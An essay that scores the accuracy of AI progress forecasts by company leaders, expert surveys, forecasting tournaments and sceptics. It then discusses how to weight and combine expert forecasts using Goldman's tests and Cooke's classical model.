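Four of the six forecasts about capability or the speaker's own products succeeded, compared with none of the four about adoption or superhuman AI. If the kind of claim made no difference, all four successes would fall in the first group by chance about 7% of the time (15 of the 210 ways to choose four forecasts from ten).

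That is suggestive at best. Altman made three of the ten forecasts and Amodei made two in a single answer, so the forecasts aren't independent. Choosing a few different statements could also change the result. The pattern is still believable, because leaders know and control much more about their own models than about how quickly other organisations adopt them. In all five misses, the leaders also expected too much too soon.

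### False and early

A forecast with a deadline is false if the event hasn't happened by then, and also early if the event happens later. Amodei's 90% forecast was false, and it was early in Anthropic's case. Musk's forecast for 2025 was also false, but nobody can yet call it early because AI smarter than any human in every respect doesn't exist.

People who defend a missed forecast as "just early" tend to relax its details. jessicata's list includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. An Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline. McLau was right that AI was getting close, but he had the wrong date and company.

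How early a forecast was also matters. Amodei expected 90% in about four and a half months, the middle of his range. Fourteen months after he spoke, Anthropic's strict count was still "more than 80%", so the wait was at least three times as long as he expected, or about twice as long on a broad count. An error of a few months hardly matters to someone planning for the next decade. One example can't show that AGI forecasts will be wrong by the same factor, but if a forecast of three years were, AGI would take six to nine years, which matters a lot more.

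The founders of AI made much larger errors. Herbert Simon was a builder by the standards of the time, having helped create one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, with Allen Newell. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match 40 years later, in 1997. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, but if that result isn't important enough to count, the theorem prediction may not have come true until 2026.

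In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. More than 40 years after that deadline, machines still can't. Like today's leaders, he did worst on his broadest claim. Critics of the time also made mistakes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who underestimated chess programs in the 1960s, made one of the two overly pessimistic forecasts in Keenable.

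Today's leaders have better evidence than Simon had. He extrapolated from a few small programs, whereas Amodei and Altman can point to years of steady improvement as models grew. They also make more forecasts with deadlines of a year or less, so the public finds out sooner when they are wrong.

### Claims still pending

Most of the leaders' boldest forecasts will come due between the end of 2026 and 2029.

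| Source | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI that can act over unlimited periods of time | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work | January 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 |
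| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Legg, 2025 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" during President Trump's term | January 2029 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than all humans combined | 2029 |

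Hassabis's forecast date for AGI has moved closer. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that in 2025 he expected it in five to ten years. His test for AGI is unusually demanding because it requires AI to come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, not just prove the existing one.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most important of those due soon. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected this in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave no probability. Amodei was less definite in public that month. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was 70% to 80% confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029.

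People will probably disagree about whether this forecast comes true, because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but still fails at most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Anthropic's definition is also less demanding than it seems. It requires AI to work on its own for hours, days or weeks, as one reader of jessicata's list pointed out, while Nobel-winning discoveries usually take years. Redwood worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss, and wanted the company to revise the forecast during 2026 if it no longer held that view.

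## How have outside experts and professional forecasters done?

Since 2022, outside experts and professional forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Their largest errors were in mathematics. AI specialists came closer than generalist forecasters on several questions about AI, but in the largest tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall. None of the main studies scored people who build frontier models separately.

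### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the scores for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

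Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
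| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

For the olympiad, the Brier scores are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought a gold medal was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they scored only slightly better because both groups were nearly sure it wouldn't happen.

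These four questions alone are not enough to rank the groups. AI did better than expected on all of them, so they favour whoever gave the higher numbers. Someone who gave every AI milestone a 100% chance would have had a perfect score.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary), which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

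The climate questions help explain why the experts' better results on AI didn't put them ahead. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may simply have been more optimistic about technology they knew well.

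Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians did slightly better than assuming no change, but they didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

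The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Good forecasters disagreed about those risks much as poor ones did, so their records can't be used to decide whose estimates are right. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

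### Surveys of AI researchers

A 2016 survey made AI researchers look like excellent forecasters. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. The score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long or to be achieved 1.5 times as fast.

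A score of 0.19 is decent but not outstanding. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) were counted as completed, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69), though nobody could have known that percentage in advance. Levermore's count also involved subjective judgements, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He counted only what companies had made public, and he rounded the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated, which probably made their score worse.

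Grace's repeat of the survey in summer 2022 gives more reason for doubt. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the two rounds and finds that nine tasks in the second came earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT did five of the tasks about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although a program had already reached that level in 2019.

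Most of the 2022 respondents were new, so some of the decline could come from different people answering. Alexander suspects another cause, which is that people tend to say a moderately hard problem is five to ten years away whenever they are asked. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If that habit produced the good results of 2016, the researchers were partly lucky.

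Their answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 they gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. The 2022 group's estimate of 2037 was closer but still more than a decade late.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

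Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of that year. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

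Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five tests:

| Test | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
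| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second figures on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared as the survey was starting. The forecasters were very close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Their only large error was on Cybench. Some had thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

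Their forecasts of OpenAI's danger ratings were less impressive. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three rose. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time.

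The forecasters' largest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had started from the true figure and tripled it, at the upper end of the growth rates many used, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

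People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. This fits the tournament's result, although these forecasts also covered only a short period.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks the same people five or six new questions roughly every month, states in advance how it will judge the answers, and gives prizes for accuracy.

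*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its first three surveys had 339 expert participants: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. They included some of the world's most-cited AI researchers. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The industry members' forecasts differed very little from the other experts'. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the evidence doesn't support the popular idea that people at AI companies are optimists and economists are sceptics.

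The leading laboratories may still disagree with the panel. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the largest AI developers made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Giving their answers more weight to correct for this didn't change the main results, but the people who declined may have answered differently from those who took part. The laboratories' chief executives have publicly forecast faster progress than the panel expects.

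#### AGI by 2050, on one condition

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AGI. The institute defined this as AI that anyone can buy, that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median date as 2050. But that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, or strictly that most panellists agree by then that it has. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall forecast:

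| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

So the experts' overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The superforecasters' median was 2047, a little earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament they expected much less from AI than the experts did, and in the panel's first surveys in 2025 they still tended to expect less. They seem to have changed their minds more than the experts since then.

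#### Short-run forecasts that AI soon overtook

No one can score the 2050 date yet, but some of the panel's near-term forecasts already look too low. In the same survey, panellists predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

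| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for tasks of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few panellists may have seen the result before they answered.

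The forecasts for eight-hour tasks look cautious too. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. If the length of tasks kept doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. That estimate could be too early if it rests on one unusually good model, but progress would have to slow a great deal for the experts' forecast of 2030 to be right.

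Experts also underestimated AI progress in an earlier survey. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was far too low, even though the jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

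#### The Millennium Prize problems

The clearest miss was again in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The experts' median probabilities, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

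OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them didn't contribute expertise in the subject. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

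If these results count, the Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The good score for 2040 is misleading, because an expert who says 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 mostly expects it to take at least several years, and it took about one.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 may have been low partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Some panellists thought this ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the Riemann proof has been "found and formally verified", but the institute won't hurry its evaluation. A strict judge could therefore wait for the result before scoring the forecasts. Still, the medians were much too low as forecasts of what AI could do in mathematics.

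Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. One who gave a low probability cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. The builder's inside knowledge was the better guide in this case. Hassabis was off by about two months and named the wrong company, while the Clay president was proved wrong within 15 months.

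Other forecasters were slow to adjust as the results arrived. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035".

#### The scenario question

The panel's most widely criticised result concerned three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

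Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description when looking back from the end of 2030, not the probability of each outcome. An expert who was certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid" should have answered 23%, even if they saw no chance of a majority choosing it. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 45% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 45% chance of winning.

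Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute had corrected its report by early December. The institute now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description. It defended the question on the grounds that forecasts can be scored against a future vote, and said the mistake didn't affect its main findings.

Critics also objected to the choice of descriptions. Even the "slow" progress description included AI that could handle about half of freelance programming jobs lasting eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option to choose. The institute replied that they only had to pick the description that matched best.

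The 23% was one of the institute's main pieces of evidence that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. The conclusion still holds without it, because the median answer to the later AGI question is 2050, decades after the dates most company leaders give. That question also depends on a vote, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answers are forecasts of an event.

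### Two longer records

A single survey can cover an unusually good or bad year for forecasters, so longer records are more informative. Air Street's State of AI Report has got about half of its forecasts right since 2018, but its accuracy up to 2024 varied a lot by subject. Counting a partly right forecast as half, it scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on only four forecasts each.

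Many of Air Street's wrong predictions expected events too soon. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened, but later than that. The tournament's participants mostly expected AI milestones later than they happened. The difference is probably because Air Street chooses events it thinks will be striking, while a tournament gives everyone the same list of questions. Air Street also gives no probabilities, so its record has no Brier score.

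Metaculus has a much larger record. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on questions in general (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the questions chosen about it may be harder.

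### Sceptics and forecasters of rapid progress

The rule for judging company leaders also works for individual commentators, with one addition. Sceptics often say something is far off without giving a date, and such a claim counts if events have already contradicted it.

The table compares claims by Gary Marcus and one other sceptic with claims by the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Alexander also wrote the comparison of the two researcher surveys.

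| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong on the plain reading |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance beyond GPT-4 | End of 2024 | Mixed: no GPT-5, but the first reasoning models |
| Marcus, April 2024 | AI won't be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, January 2025 | AI agents will be unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Mostly right |
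| Clay institute's president, June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | None | Wrong |
| Alexander, June 2022 | AI will draw complicated scenes as described | June 2025 | Right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed: 80.9% even at the end of the year |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld | Mid-2025 | Missed, but AI got there by the end of the year |
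| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China's government takes over and merges the country's AI research | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Right |

Marcus did well on a forecast with a deadline. He offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet against the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he would have won. But he was wrong to claim more broadly that deep learning was running out of room to improve, because models built mainly on deep learning kept getting much better. Marcus would say that he meant deep learning by itself, and that later systems also use other kinds of software, but most readers of "hitting a wall" would not have expected that much improvement.

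His successes were also easier to achieve, because most dramatic events don't happen in any given year. Suppose AGI arrives in the tenth year from now. A sceptic who says "not this year" every year will be right nine times out of ten, but the resulting Brier score of 0.10 is slightly worse than the 0.09 for someone who gives it a 10% chance every year. The sceptic will also have given no warning of the year AGI arrives.

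*AI 2027* mostly predicted developments too early. Its authors have checked their scenario against events more carefully than most forecasters do, and in mid-2026 they estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, something the scenario puts two years away would take 27 to 34 months. However, that estimate left out the two missed test scores, which they had dropped because the dates had passed. Among the measures they still tracked, their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in American opinion polls.

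A scenario can also be roughly on schedule for 20 months and then go wrong. Most of the alarming events in *AI 2027* happen in 2027, after AI starts to speed up its own development, and the scenario's record so far mainly covers the less dramatic part.

The olympiad gold medal allows a more direct comparison, because Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both gave odds on it in early 2022. Yudkowsky, who had never worked at a frontier laboratory, put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at more than 16%. Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI until the year before, put it below 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score is therefore at most 0.71 and Christiano's at least 0.85. Neither score is good, but Yudkowsky did better than Christiano and both groups in the 2022 tournament.

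### Builders against everyone else

Those two individual comparisons conflict. Hassabis was closer than the Clay institute's president about the Millennium problems, but Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano about the olympiad. The larger studies don't resolve the conflict, because they don't group people by whether they build AI.

| Study | Groups compared | Why it doesn't test builders |
|---|---|---|
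| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts | An AI expert need not have trained a frontier model |
| 2016 researcher survey | None; the score is for the median answer | It mixes university and company researchers |
| AI Digest survey | People with short and long AGI timelines | The published scores aren't broken down by employer |
| LEAP | Policy, industry, computer science and economics | Few members work at leading laboratories |

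The domain experts in the tournament weren't well ahead, which is still evidence that knowing a lot about AI isn't enough to make someone a much better forecaster. But they didn't have what builders have, such as results from unreleased models, so a laboratory's staff might have done better.

LEAP could eventually test this, since it knows where its members work and will score their forecasts. But 20 people from the leading companies, some of them at Nvidia, are too few to reveal a modest difference. With 20 people in one group and the 263 experts from outside industry in the other, a standard calculation gives the smallest gap in average accuracy that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

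2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/263) ≈ 0.65 standard deviations

That is more than three times the largest gap between groups of participants in the 2022 tournament. The panel would probably fail to detect a real advantage for builders unless that advantage was very large.

The company leaders' record can't be fairly compared with the tournament's because the two groups answered different questions. The leaders chose their own, while most of the tournament's AI questions were about test scores, which rose unusually fast. A fair test would need a few hundred laboratory staff to answer the same questions as outsiders on the same day.

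## How much weight should each forecast get?

How much weight a forecast deserves depends on the question. Leaders of AI companies deserve extra weight on what their own next models will do, but less weight than other forecasters on how quickly businesses will adopt AI. Nobody has earned extra weight on when superintelligence will arrive, because very few of the predicted dates have passed, and those predictions were wrong. A good forecasting record doesn't settle whether anyone *should* build it.

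### Goldman's five tests

Most people can't judge a technical dispute about AI, so they have to decide how far to trust the people in it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

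A layperson usually can't check the arguments directly, because most of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be well rehearsed. This is a danger with chief executives who give interviews all the time.

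Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could exist because companies funded studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knew only who funded a study would have had some idea of how far to trust its result.

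AI companies also make forecasts when they want money from investors. In a video for Anthropic's IPO, Dario Amodei said that AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved medical problems in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). He didn't invent this forecast for the IPO, because he had written about the same goals in October 2024, assuming powerful AI arrived first. But Anthropic was also raising money in 2024.

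OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 on the day it confidentially filed for an IPO, as 新智元 points out in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). OpenAI said that AI might be doing a considerable share of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. That is easier to achieve than the automated AI researcher it had promised in October 2025 for the same date.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A layperson can therefore check an expert's record without becoming an expert. The record is more convincing when there were many possible answers, since a yes-or-no forecast can easily be right by luck.

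Astronomers use the same method for every eclipse, so success with one is good evidence about the next. Forecasting test scores and forecasting superintelligence may take quite different skills. Here is how the five tests apply to three typical forecasters:

| Test | Laboratory leader | Academic critic | Superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Rest partly on secret evidence that critics can't answer | Usually public and detailed | Often short, sometimes only a number |
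| Agreement | Colleagues share an employer and the same data | Other critics may cite the same published failures | Members of a forecasting group see one another's reasoning |
| Qualifications | Has built AI, which isn't forecasting | Has done research, perhaps in a narrow field | Has forecast well, mostly on politics and current events |
| Interests | Shares, investment and recruitment | A reputation for scepticism | Usually small, and some tournaments pay for accuracy |
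| Record | Fairly good on the company's own models, too early on adoption | Few claims with dates | Good in general, but too low on AI |

None of the three does best on every test. The superforecaster has the fewest conflicts of interest and the most relevant qualification, but the laboratory leader has seen evidence that the other two haven't.

### Earning weight on questions with known answers

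Goldman's tests can show which expert to prefer, but not by how much. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, called the "classical model", for turning experts' records into numerical weights. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The experts first answer calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The organisers then calculate two scores.

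*Statistical accuracy* is roughly the probability that an expert with sound ranges would get results at least as bad as those observed. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten values, that probability is about 1 in 110,000 when seven true values fall outside the ranges, and about 26% when two do, which is no reason to doubt the ranges.

*Informativeness* measures how narrow the ranges are. A forecast that AI companies will earn between $0 and $100 trillion next year would be right, but too wide to be useful.

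The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to experts below a minimum level of accuracy. They then apply the weights to the questions they want answered.

In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, and this almost never produced differences as large as the real ones.

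Testing the weights on the same questions used to set them would be circular, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues included more studies, performance weights won in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this result would be about one in five million.

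Performance weighting beat equal weighting because its ranges were narrower. Its average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could reasonably keep equal weights.

The way forecasts are combined can matter more than the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but combining their whole ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining whole ranges equally, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. So most of the improvement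 came from using the ranges. A laboratory leader who gives only a single year for AGI leaves out much of the information needed to combine that forecast well with others.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote all three of these papers, so Goldman's test of interests applies to him too. Robert Clemen was less impressed, finding that performance weights won in only 9 of 14 earlier studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage in 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these critics removed one question at a time, which automatically lowers the weight of experts who would have done well on the missing question. That objection is fair, but an independent team repeating the newer analysis would be more convincing.

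Nobody can yet give AI's best-known forecasters weights of this kind, because they haven't answered the same questions. The 33 studies used only 7 to 17 calibration questions each, so a panel of laboratory leaders, critics and superforecasters could earn weights within a year by forecasting a dozen test scores, prices and revenues. Those weights would be useful for forecasting the following year, but much less useful for forecasting superintelligence.

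### Combining three forecasts

Suppose a laboratory leader gives some event a 60% chance, an AI researcher at a university gives it 30% and a superforecaster gives it 15%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is:

(60% + 30% + 15%) ÷ 3 = 35%

If the event is of a kind that laboratory leaders have tended to expect too soon, the leader might get a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each:

(0.2 × 60%) + (0.4 × 30%) + (0.4 × 15%) = 30%

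Some forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5, 30% is 0.429 and 15% is 0.176. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

∛(1.5 × 0.429 × 0.176) ≈ 0.484

0.484 ÷ 1.484 ≈ 33%

The three results are close together, even though one forecast is four times as high as another. A much larger change in the weights does make a difference. If the question were about the leader's own next model, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 might be reasonable, and the result would be 45%.

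The choice of average matters most when one forecaster is nearly certain. If the superforecaster said 0.1% instead of 15%, the ordinary average would fall only to 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 8%. The lower figure is appropriate if the superforecaster has often been right when saying 0.1%. Otherwise, one overconfident person has far too much influence on the result. Few people can show such a record on AI, so the ordinary average is safer.

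When a forecaster's error is consistent, correcting for it is also better than giving the forecasts less weight. If a leader's forecasts always came true but took twice as long as the leader said, it would be better to double the predicted time. Existing records are too short to show whether any leader is that consistent.

### Forecasters who share sources

Adding forecasters helps only if they know or notice different things. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same claim from a hundred followers adds nothing to hearing it from the guru, however reliable the guru is.

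Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it moves someone who started at 50% to 67%. What a second endorsement adds depends on how the second person reached it:

| Second person | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
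| Copies the first expert | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Copies the first expert most of the time | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Checks the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Judges independently, with equal skill | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Someone who often disagrees with the first expert adds no information if the disagreement is unrelated to the truth, as in the second row, while someone who starts from the expert's argument adds some by looking hard for mistakes in it.

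The same problem affects averages. If three people at one laboratory say 60% because they have seen the same results, counting them separately alongside the 30% and the 15% gives an average of 45%, while counting them as one forecast gives 35%.

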